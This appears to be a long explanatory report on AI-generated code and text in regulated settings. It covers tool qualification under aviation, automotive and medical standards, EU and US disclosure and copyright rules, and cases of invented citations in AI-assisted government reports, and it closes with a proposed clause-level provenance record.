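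*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres works for Astra Labs, which is developing a product to manage unqualified AI use and so benefits if manufacturers agree. The claim is convincing for a model that writes flight code. It is less certain at TQL-5, because Pothon explains that the requirements at that level need to cover only the functions the user relies on. A manufacturer might be able to write such requirements for a model that does one narrow check, though an ordinary analysis program would often be easier to qualify for the same job.

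#### Using the output without qualifying the tool

A manufacturer can avoid having to qualify a tool by checking its output. EASA (2026) applied this rule to AI-based tools in general in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It said that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA did not mention coding assistants by name, but the rule fits them well.

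An agent could therefore draft the elevator code without being qualified. Engineers would still review the draft against the requirements, someone else would write the tests, and the team would measure coverage as usual, so the agent would save time only on writing the code.

Seres adds that a manufacturer using an unqualified model needs to track everything the model generates and whether a person has reviewed it. This tracking needs to cover more than source code, all of which the team reviews anyway, because engineers can also use models to write requirements, tests, analyses and review notes. If a model filled in the review checklist for the elevator code, the team relied on an unqualified tool for a required check, and an auditor could discover this only if somebody had recorded it.

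### Cars: ISO 26262

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises how ISO 26262 works. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how easily a driver could keep control. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D bringing the strictest requirements. Braking functions often get ASIL D.

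The standard also asks how much confidence the manufacturer needs in each software tool. Suppose an AI assistant writes the function that sets brake pressure in an emergency stop. Engineers classify it in two steps:

1. **Tool impact.** If a faulty tool could neither introduce an error into the car's software nor fail to detect one, its impact is TI1. The assistant could easily get the pressure calculation wrong, so its impact is TI2.
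2. **Tool error detection.** Engineers judge how likely it is that someone will prevent or catch the assistant's errors. The rating is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less.

Together these give a tool confidence level (TCL), where a higher number means that the manufacturer needs more evidence about the tool:

| What the brake team does with the assistant's code | Detection | Result |
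|---|---|---|
| One engineer reviews it line by line, another writes tests from the requirements, and the team tries it on real brake hardware | TD1 | TCL1 |
| An engineer reviews it and runs tests from the requirements, but few of the tests cover timing | TD2 | TCL2 |
| The assistant also writes the tests, and an engineer skims both | TD3 | TCL3 |

The standard doesn't attach percentages to the ratings, so these three cases are illustrations. But the effect on the car can be large. If the assistant put faults into 20 of 1,000 functions, checks that caught 95% of them would miss one, while checks that caught half would miss ten.

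A tool rated TCL1 needs no qualification. For a tool rated TCL2 or TCL3 and used on ASIL D software, the standard most strongly recommends validating the tool or using one developed to a safety standard. Both are hard with a language model, so a brake team's realistic option is to check the model's code well enough to justify TCL1.

The classification depends on how a team uses the tool, so the same version of the same assistant can be TCL1 in one team and TCL3 in another. A supplier's claim that its assistant is "suitable for ISO 26262" therefore means little until someone checks how the team uses the output.

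Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future* describes a use where detection should be fairly good. The company built an AI tool with Microsoft to help engineers make their code comply with MISRA, a widely used set of rules for C and C++. An ordinary analysis program can check whether a violation is gone without relying on the model. But it can't check whether the car still brakes correctly with the new code, so the team has to test that separately.

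#### MISRA's decision to treat AI code as handwritten

MISRA, the consortium behind those rules, has taken the clearest position on AI-written code. DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* reports that the 2025 edition of the rules for C treats AI-generated code the same as handwritten code, so MISRA's adjusted rules for code from automatic generators don't apply to it. The report comes from an announcement by Parasoft, which sells tools for checking compliance.

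Those adjusted rules assume an automatic code generator, which MISRA (2025) defines as a program that translates a model (a diagram in a modelling language) into source code. MISRA compares this to compiling. In eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, a representative of the toolmaker Perforce describes the result as code that no human ever reads or modifies. A rule against names in which the letter l could be mistaken for the digit 1 is pointless for such code, but it makes sense for an AI agent's code, which people have to review and will probably edit.

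An engineer can also run the diagram as a simulation, so ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing, in which the team gives the diagram and the generated code the same inputs and compares the results. A prompt such as "limit brake pressure on ice" can't be run, so someone has to work out the right answers separately. MISRA's rules class only the diagram translators with compilers, although Torvalds compared AI to a compiler when he rejected the Linux kernel's disclosure rule.

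### Medical devices: IEC 62304 and the FDA

IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes. Software is in Class A if it can't contribute to an unacceptable risk of harm, in Class B if it could contribute to a non-serious injury, and in Class C if it could contribute to a death or serious injury. The code for the infusion pump's dose limit would normally be in Class C, because an overdose can kill.

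The standard requires manufacturers to trace requirements to tests and to the measures that control each risk, and to assess whether a change creates a new hazard. For Classes B and C, they must also control any tools and settings that could affect the software, though the standard has nothing like DO-330's qualification levels. The usual example is the compiler version, and by the same reasoning manufacturers should also control the AI model's version and the agent's instruction files.

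IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to identify "software of unknown provenance", which includes ready-made libraries and older code without adequate development records, and to watch for published faults in it. Code that an agent writes for the pump doesn't obviously belong in this category, because the manufacturer is developing it under its own process. But if the agent reproduces a function from a public library almost word for word, the pump contains third-party code that the manufacturer hasn't identified. The manufacturer would then not know that a fault report for that library applies to the pump. GitHub's code-referencing logs, which flag such matches, could help prevent this.

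The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance for a device's own software and the software used to make the device. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software used in production and quality systems, and says it can apply to AI tools. It recommends matching the amount of checking to the risk. It refers manufacturers to the FDA's older *General Principles of Software Validation* for verifying and validating a device's own software.

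If an agent wrote the script that tests finished pumps at the factory, the February 2026 guidance would apply, but for a dose limit written by the agent, the manufacturer would follow the older 2002 guidance. According to the FDA's summary of the 2002 guidance, testing alone is often not enough to establish confidence in software, so manufacturers should also work to prevent defects. This is reasonable advice for AI-written code, but it does not specifically address how to supervise an agent. Both guidance documents are recommendations, and manufacturers can depart from them if they meet the underlying regulations in another way.

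### Rules about AI inside the product

Most new AI safety rules in these industries cover AI that runs inside the product, such as a neural network that spots other aircraft in a camera image. The network's behaviour in flight depends on its training data, so regulators want evidence about that data. But when an AI agent writes ordinary C code for an aircraft, the model itself does not run on board, and engineers can inspect and test the code by familiar methods.

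Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate project from the agency's rulemaking on AI trustworthiness and its AI concept paper. The latest draft of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) put out for comment until August, extends its guidance to systems that may operate with no human present. EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 also concern AI-based systems, and Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency will address generative AI later. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI-based safety systems in the vehicle.

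The most relevant upcoming standard is probably ISO 22440, a draft on AI and functional safety. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until ISO publishes it, companies have to apply rules designed for compilers and code checkers.

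The FAA appears to have issued no equivalent of EASA's statement on AI tools. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set rules for the agency's own employees and contractors, and expired in March 2026. *BWB and AI*, by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, finds no FAA rule or circular on AI-based aircraft design and predicts that the agency will hold AI-generated designs to existing requirements.

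Assessors face a similar gap when AI helps write the safety evidence itself. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL have no formal criteria for accepting such evidence. If a manufacturer's AI agent writes both the brake code and the argument that the code is safe, the manufacturer can't know in advance whether an assessor will accept that argument.

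### Does it matter who wrote the code?

There is a good argument that these standards make authorship irrelevant, because they have never relied on trust in the programmer. An engineer with 30 years' experience still has to trace Level A code to requirements and have someone else check it. If those checks catch an experienced engineer's mistakes, they should catch an agent's too. EASA's and MISRA's positions fit this reasoning, and it seems mostly right for the code itself. But it assumes that the checks stay as strong as before, and AI can weaken them in at least three ways.

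#### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

Seres gives an example of a useless generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test works out the expected answer by calling the function it is supposed to be testing. In simplified form:

```
assert(convert(1000) == convert(1000));
```

This will pass however wrong the conversion is. It also runs the function's code, so the coverage figures will look fine.

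A reviewer should spot a test like that, but a misreading shared by the code and its test is harder to see. If the requirement is to limit the elevator "above 250 knots", an agent might write code that also applies the limit at exactly 250, and then write a test that expects this. The test would pass even though both are wrong. Having a different model write the tests would only partly help.

The useful facts to record are which person, model and session wrote each test, and whether the author could see the code at the time. If the same session wrote both the code and the test, someone should write new tests from the requirement alone, especially for values right at the limit.

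#### Reviewers who get tired

Human review became less common at the company that He and colleagues studied. A manufacturer following DO-178C can't skip a required review, so the more likely failure is that engineers sign for reviews they did badly, because an agent produces code faster than they can read it carefully.

A reviewer's name doesn't show how carefully they checked the code, so it would help to also record the size of each change, how long the reviewer had it open and what problems they found. An auditor who saw that someone had approved 2,000 lines in four minutes, with no comments, would know to have them reviewed again. These records couldn't prove that a slower review was careful, though.

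#### Models that change without notice

A manufacturer can keep a copy of a compiler for 20 years, but an AI company can update or withdraw a hosted model at any time. The company may also change the instructions or software around the model without changing its name. FAA guidance calls for an impact analysis when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, and a manufacturer can't do that analysis if it doesn't know about the change.

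This matters less when people fully verify every output, because they check the new model's code as thoroughly as the old model's. It matters more for the brake team's TCL1 rating, which depends on the team's belief that its checks catch the kinds of error the assistant makes. If an update replaced obvious crashes with subtle timing faults, the same checks could catch far fewer errors, and the rating would no longer be justified.

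To deal with this, the team needs the exact model version, the settings and the date of each session. "Assisted-by: LLM" contains none of these. The team could also run an open-weight model on its own computers and record the model file's digest, so that it could later check whether the model had changed.

The same facts would help after an accident, because DO-178C's records link each piece of code to its requirements and tests but not to the model that wrote it.

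## When does the law require AI authorship to be disclosed?

The law requires people to disclose AI authorship in only a few situations. The EU requires it for published text on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes responsibility for it. The United States requires it from anyone who registers a copyright in partly AI-generated work. Neither rule requires a manufacturer to tell its customers that AI wrote the code in a product. An EU ministry can also publish an AI-drafted regulation without a label if an official has checked it.

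### Published text in the EU

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to disclose that it used AI to write or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, makes an exception if a person has reviewed the material or exercised editorial control over it, provided that a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

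This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but did not delay the labelling of published text. It gave some AI companies until 2 December to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, according to the amendment quoted in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The labelling duty doesn't cover text published before August, but it does cover text that AI wrote before then and an organisation published later.

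The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as human review, although they don't bind the courts. Someone with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text is not enough. The name and contact details of whoever is editorially responsible should also be public.

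#### A ministry's safety rule

Suppose a health ministry has a model draft a rule that infusion pumps must keep their dose limits after a power cut, and publishes the rule on its website. The duty to disclose falls on the ministry, not on the official who typed the prompt. Public health is clearly a matter of public interest, and the Commission interprets "informing" broadly enough to cover any text meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. A careful ministry would therefore assume that the duty applies, although it could argue that a rule exists to bind manufacturers, not to inform the public.

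Whether the rule needs a label then depends on what the official did:

| What happened before publication | Label required? |
|---|---|
| An official who understands pumps checked the facts and requirements, and the ministry took responsibility | No |
| The official corrected the spelling and approved the rule | Yes |
| A second AI system reviewed the rule and the official skimmed it | Yes |
| The official reviewed the rule properly, then had AI rewrite a section | Yes, unless someone reviews the new version |

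The first case closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples of exempt text, a public safety warning that AI wrote and an official approved. A manufacturer reading the pump rule would therefore have no way to know that a model had generated its wording.

There is a reasonable case for this exemption. If an expert has checked every requirement, it matters less who or what wrote the first draft, and a label might make people distrust a good rule. But the exemption depends on how good the review is, and outsiders can't see that. Officials with a lot of AI drafts to review could easily start approving them without comment, as many of the code reviewers studied by He and colleagues did.

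#### What the code of practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out voluntary measures for meeting these duties. Except for media companies with their own editorial rules, signatories that rely on the exemption must have a human review policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures that ensure adequate review. But they don't have to document individual reviews, so a ministry that signed could show an inspector a good policy and have no evidence that anyone had checked the pump rule.

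This seems a serious weakness for safety rules. A short note recording who checked the draft, which sources they checked it against, and what they changed would take a few minutes to write. The code allows signatories to record the type of review and the AI's role but doesn't require them to.

When a label is necessary, signatories put an "AI" icon or an equivalent near the headline or at the top of the text. The EU's icon does not identify the model, but it comes in one version for fully generated material and another for material that AI modified, because user tests found that adding a word made the label clearer.

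About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The published list includes the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania, but no national ministry. Organisations that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and may get more requests for information, so a ministry that hasn't signed has a practical reason to keep records of its reviews.

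Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for EU institutions is €750,000. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities, so the ministry might face no fine.

### Source code

EU law treats code much more leniently than prose. The separate marking duty in Article 50(2) requires AI companies to make their systems' text output detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission excludes source code and any comments that form an integral part of it. It reasons that the duty protects people from deception, whereas code is for computers to run.

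That reasoning fits safety-critical code badly, because engineers have to read the code that sets a pump's dose limit in order to review it. Still, the exclusion probably does them little harm, because watermarks are unreliable in short fixes and reviewers couldn't use them to learn what the author had tested.

The law is less clear about the text around the code. A pull request description is ordinary prose that people read, so if an agent writes a long one, the agent's maker might have to mark it as AI-generated, even though the code it describes needs no mark.

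The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, sets security requirements for most products that contain software. Manufacturers must assess security risks, take care when using third-party components, list at least the top-level ones in a software bill of materials, and document how they designed and developed the product. None of these duties requires them to record whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. The Act also excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules, so it wouldn't apply to the infusion pump, the brake controller or the elevator software.

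### Copyright registration in the United States

Of the authorities discussed here, only the US Copyright Office requires disclosure about code, and it does so to establish ownership. Its March 2023 registration guidance tells applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to claim only what a person contributed. According to a passage quoted in LPAR, someone who puts AI-generated text into a larger work should claim the human-written parts, and someone who creatively arranged human and AI material can claim the arrangement.

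Registration relies heavily on applicants' honesty. Applicants who register a long program normally submit only the first and last 25 pages of source code, so the Office may never see the AI-generated parts. The main deterrent to dishonesty is that a registration can fail to support a lawsuit if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth.

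Most open-source contributors never have to make this disclosure, because copyright arises automatically when a person writes something original, and they need to register it only to sue in the United States over an American work.

#### How much human work is enough?

US courts have settled only that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. A federal appeals court held this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as the sole author of an image, so the court didn't need to decide how much human contribution would have been enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

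In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, at least with the tools then available. A person can still own creative changes they make to the output, or a creative arrangement of it. Courts don't have to accept this view, and *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a lawsuit over an image that took more than 600 prompts, challenges it.

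Under the Office's view, the developer of the pump fix may own no copyright in it. The agent wrote the function, and the developer's changes to one constant and one condition are probably too small to count as authorship.

This matters for open-source licences because they give permission to use code on certain conditions. If nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, nobody needs permission to copy it, and the conditions have no force under copyright law. The consequences are greatest for licences like the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code.

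### Does hiding AI code weaken the kernel's licence?

LPAR argues that the law requires AI authorship to be disclosed. It also argues that the kernel developers' decision to drop their AI tag will let American companies ignore the GPL, because nobody can claim US copyright in the kernel if nobody can tell which parts AI wrote. LPAR acknowledges that the case law is unsettled.

This claim is too broad when applied to the whole kernel. People have been writing Linux since 1991, and new AI-generated code doesn't cancel the copyright in what they wrote. Contributors or their employers generally keep the rights to their work, so a developer who sues only has to identify their own human-written code.

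The argument is stronger for new code. Suppose a model writes 700 lines of a 1,000-line driver, a developer writes the other 300, and a company copies the driver into a closed product. The developer could sue over the 300 lines, and perhaps over the arrangement of the whole. But the company could reply that AI wrote most of the driver, and the developer might then have to show which parts a human wrote.

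A developer who can't do this could lose a copyright suit. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2023), another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a software copyright claim because SAS hadn't shown which parts of its program were still protected by copyright. The case wasn't about AI, but a plaintiff with no record of who wrote what could run into the same problem.

The kernel's tag would have been poor evidence in such a case, because it applied to whole commits rather than individual lines, and most commits lacked it. The sign-off wouldn't help much either, since it certifies the right to submit code, not ownership of the copyright. A developer who wants to be able to enforce the GPL would do better to keep session logs or a line-by-line record.

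Disclosure can even make copying easier. From a public record that a model wrote lines 1 to 700, a company can learn which lines it can probably copy without following the GPL. Without that record, it risks copying lines that somebody owns. The main threat to the GPL is therefore the growing share of AI-written code, and labels would mostly show how large that share had become.

### AI developers' safety frameworks

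California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to describe to what extent an AI system was involved, even if the model being assessed drafted the summary.

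SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published a test result that a model made up could break this rule, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither appears to require disclosure of AI drafting.

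The EU's labelling rule may reach further, to a framework for preventing catastrophes. The European Commission counts investor information in a listed company's reports as public-interest text, and such a framework seems at least as relevant to the public. The rule can also apply to American companies that direct their text at readers in the EU. Most developers would presumably rely on the human-review exemption. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft are all listed as signatories to the code for marking AI output, but not for labelling published text.

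### Rules for officials

Some governments have rules for their own staff, and these differ in what staff should tell readers about AI use. Canada's federal guide on generative AI comes closest to a general labelling rule, because it advises institutions to identify content produced with AI. However, it is only guidance, and a reader can't tell whether an unlabelled document followed it.

California's SB 896 (2024) is binding but narrower. When a state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits, it must include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a human employee. This would cover an AI-drafted letter about someone's unemployment benefits, but not an AI-drafted regulation on how the state calculates those benefits.

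Australia's policy on AI in government requires agencies to publish statements about how they use AI. Such a statement might disclose that a department drafts documents with AI, but it wouldn't identify which ones.

### Documents outside the rules

The largest gap is in documents that companies send privately to regulators and assessors. Article 50(4) applies only to published text, so it wouldn't cover a pump manufacturer's confidential test report or a carmaker's argument that its brakes are safe. The European Commission similarly gives a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on legal compliance as an example of text outside the rule. An assessor who wants to know whether AI wrote the safety evidence will usually have to ask, and can refuse to accept the evidence without an answer.

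The separate marking duty may partly make up for the missing label when human review exempts an official document from labelling. AI companies must make detection tools available to people who may come across their systems' output. A manufacturer could run the ministry's pump rule through such a tool and might find that a model wrote the draft, if the mark survived editing and copying. But the result wouldn't show whether the official had checked the dose limit.

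## What has happened when AI drafted laws, regulations and official reports?

The public has usually learned that AI helped write an official document because someone looked up a cited source and found that it didn't exist. Since 2025 this has happened with a welfare review in Australia, an education plan in Canada and a draft AI policy in South Africa, and a US judge has suspected the same of a set of health funding rules. None of these documents seems to have carried an AI disclosure when first published. These cases are a skewed sample, because an invented source is the easiest mistake for an outsider to catch, and AI drafts that are good or have subtler faults mostly go unnoticed.

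### Why text is harder to check than code

If an agent writes faulty code for the infusion pump, the compiler may reject it or a test may fail, but nobody can compile or run a regulation. Suppose the health ministry's AI-drafted pump rule covers any "power interruption", defined as "any loss of mains supply". The definition reads well, but a pump that loses its limit during a battery change would comply. An engineer can find the matching fault in the code by removing the battery, but someone reviewing the rule has to think of batteries, which the definition doesn't mention.

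Software can check that each cross-reference leads to a real section, that a defined term has the same meaning throughout, and that a cited article exists. It can't check that a definition covers the right cases, because that depends on what the ministry wanted. When an official misunderstands a subject, the writing is often muddled, which warns the reader. AI drafts give less of this warning because a model can get the subject wrong in clear, confident sentences.

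Policy documents also lack the line-by-line history that Git gives programmers. A draft may pass between officials, consultants, lawyers and ministers' offices as a word-processor file. Once someone accepts the tracked changes and sends on a clean copy, the next reader can't see who wrote what. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University. The American public usually doesn't know which staff worked on a rule, or whether an outside interest supplied the wording. Dooling argues that this was perhaps acceptable while everyone could assume that agencies controlled how their rules were written, and that AI has destroyed that assumption. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI on particular rules, so people who want to challenge improper AI use can't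 tell which rules it affected.

### Invented sources in three countries

#### Australia

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers, and published the 237-page report in July 2025. According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) adds that the report contained a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

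A deputy secretary at Deloitte's client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, wrote to the firm asking for a full check of the references and for "your personal assurance" that someone would verify the final report before the department received it. The corrected version went online on a Friday before a long weekend. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The original had not mentioned this, according to BusinessNow. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee but maintained that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

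According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, Deloitte found poor traceability between the penalty system's rules and the legislation behind them, among other faults. The claims in the first version of Deloitte's report were also hard to trace to their sources.

#### Newfoundland and Labrador

The province's Education Accord, a ten-year plan with 110 recommendations, came out in August 2025. It had at least 15 citations to articles and documents that don't exist, according to a CBC report quoted by Price (2025) in *Canada*. One citation was to a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) traces it to a University of Victoria style guide, which had made up the film as an example of how to format a citation.

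The education minister at the time, Bernard Davis, insisted that nobody had used AI to write the report, according to VOCM. After a change of government, the education department blamed "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI". The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the department also hinted that the errors had come from inside the government. The two professors who chaired the project had said they wrote the report with "significant written input" from committees and advisers. Davis may well have believed his own denial, since there were so many contributors and apparently no record of who had added which reference.

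The plan had cost more than $755,000. The new premier's office said it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*, though the education department promised strict review of any AI use. CTV News then reported false citations in a second provincial document, Deloitte's ten-year plan for health care hiring. One citation was to a nonexistent article on whether recruiting health workers locally is cost-effective. A government might reasonably have based hiring decisions on the article's supposed results.

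#### South Africa

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to the African News Agency. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April after the press reported that it cited fictitious sources. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, and the draft itself had called for "vigilant human oversight" of AI.

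Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), and promised consequences for the people who had drafted and checked the policy. Like Davis in Newfoundland, the minister was guessing about his own department's document. DLA Piper infers that AI generated the policy itself. That doesn't follow, because an official could have written every paragraph and asked a chatbot only for supporting references.

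### Seven footnotes in an American court

The American case went furthest, because a judge examined the citations. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the conditions for its teen pregnancy prevention grants. Every funded program now had to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. The funding notices cited seven articles in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) goes through what Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, found when she looked them up:

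- Two did not exist in any journal.
- Three had real authors, but the journals named had never published them. The authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere.
- The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two.

The real articles HHS cited didn't support its claims either. One, cited for a claim about how adolescents make sexual decisions, was about infection rates among adults with several partners.

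On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper called citations like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until the case is decided, but did not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled.

The judge devoted one passage of a 61-page opinion to HHS's citations of studies that appear not to exist, and also faulted HHS for vague terms and for changing its policy without acknowledging the change. HealthDay (2026) overstated the role of the citations when it reported that the judge blocked the changes after ruling that HHS had backed them with such studies. By law, three quarters of the program's money must go to repeating programs that rigorous evaluation has already shown to work. HHS itself had written that standards for teaching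 body literacy hardly existed anywhere in the country, so it would have lacked a proven program to repeat even if all seven articles had been real.

### What an invented source shows

If a cited source doesn't exist, nobody opened it, whether a model or a person made it up. An invented source is therefore good evidence of careless checking. It is somewhat weaker evidence of AI use, because people also copy references from other papers and get the journal wrong. *Schoolyard Games* could have come from a model or from someone who pasted in the style guide's example and forgot to replace it.

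This kind of failure takes little work to prevent. Davis defended the Education Accord by pointing out that only 15 of about 450 sources were false, around 3%. If an official had picked 20 of the 450 at random and tried to open them, the chance of finding at least one false source would have been about 50%. With 50 sources, it would have been 83%. Checking 50 would have taken perhaps a day, and finding one false source would have justified checking the rest.

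A report can cite invented sources and still reach correct conclusions. Deloitte and Davis both made this defence, and either could be right, because the writers may have drawn their conclusions from interviews or system tests and added the references afterwards. The law firm Fasken (2026) expected South Africa's policy to keep its general direction because that came from a 2024 government framework. But a reader of any of these documents can't tell which references the conclusions were based on.

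A document whose sources all exist can still omit an important exception or shift a definition, as in the "mains supply" example. Such mistakes are more dangerous than invented sources because there is no dead link for a journalist to find. The US housing department (HUD) ran into one when it tried out an AI tool for finding regulations to delete. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reproduces a press report in which an employee said the tool had sometimes judged a regulation to go beyond the law when it didn't, because "the AI read the language wrong". The employee caught this by knowing the statute, but a reviewer who didn't know it might have agreed to delete a valid rule.

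Invented sources will probably become rarer, since software can easily check that a reference exists. That will make official documents somewhat better, but it will also remove the main way outsiders have discovered careless AI drafting.

### The case for AI drafting, and the replies

The US Department of Transportation writes the rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft its rules with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues, "We want good enough." A complex rule can take months or years to write, but Zerzan wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write it.

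Speed is a serious argument for drafting rules with AI, even if Zerzan put it badly. If officials spend three years on a rule about a known pipeline danger, the danger remains all that time, so it matters which part of the three years AI can remove.

At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules. The presenter typed in keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The document was presumably mostly preamble, the part where an agency explains its reasons. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad".

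The preamble matters because US courts judge whether a rule is reasonable by the reasons the agency gave when it made the rule. In the HHS case, the government's lawyers offered milder readings of the policy at the hearing, and Judge Cooper rejected them because HHS hadn't written them. If a model writes the preamble after officials have chosen the rule, the court may be reviewing reasons that no official ever held. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with rules but calls policy decisions "human terrain". Former federal officials have also warned that courts may overturn rules associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Having to start again would cancel out any time the agency had saved by using AI.

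DOT also had fewer people to check the drafts. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, more than 100 of them lawyers. Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". If the remaining staff receive several times as many drafts, they may become as overloaded as the code reviewers that He and colleagues studied.

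The second argument for AI is that it can read more than any official. The tool at HUD, called SweetREX, came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* reports that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations. A model could also compare a draft pump rule with every existing rule on medical devices and list the conflicts. But if SweetREX misread the law in even 2% of 1,000 sections, reviewers would get 20 wrong answers mixed in with 980 right ones.

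DOGE also claimed that SweetREX could analyse more than 100,000 public comments on a proposed rule in 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for human staff. The human figure is roughly 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Department of Labor employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions were "wildly incorrect" and that the job often took weeks. If it does take weeks, SweetREX could save even more time than DOGE claimed, but it is hard to trust DOGE's claims about replacing work it understood so poorly.

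AI seems better suited to finding problems than to writing clauses. An official can check a suspected conflict between two rules within minutes by reading both, but has to check an AI-written clause against everything it should cover.

#### Open uses

Sorting public comments comes closest to an open and successful use of AI. US agencies have used AI for years to sort comments and to translate. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that agencies now report such tools themselves, and that the Treasury has reported one that can draft regulatory documents. None of this has led to a scandal like the ones above, but that is weak evidence of success. A comment filed under the wrong heading wouldn't cause a scandal, and a general entry for a drafting tool doesn't show which rules it was used to draft.

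### A provenance record for policy

A usable record for a policy would have an entry for every clause. For the pump rule, one entry might look like this:

```
Clause 4(2)  "Power interruption" means any loss of mains or battery supply.
Aim          M. Osei, 3 March: limits must survive every kind of power loss
Draft        Model and version, session 12; L. Brandt added "or battery"
Sources      Incident report 118: L. Brandt opened it on 9 March
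Approval     M. Osei, 14 March, for this exact wording
```

The aim matters most, because a reviewer can test the clause against it. A reviewer who reads the aim, "every kind of power loss", next to the clause, "any loss of mains supply", has a fair chance of noticing the gap. The approval should lapse if anyone changes the wording, just as an attestation stops matching a file once someone edits it.

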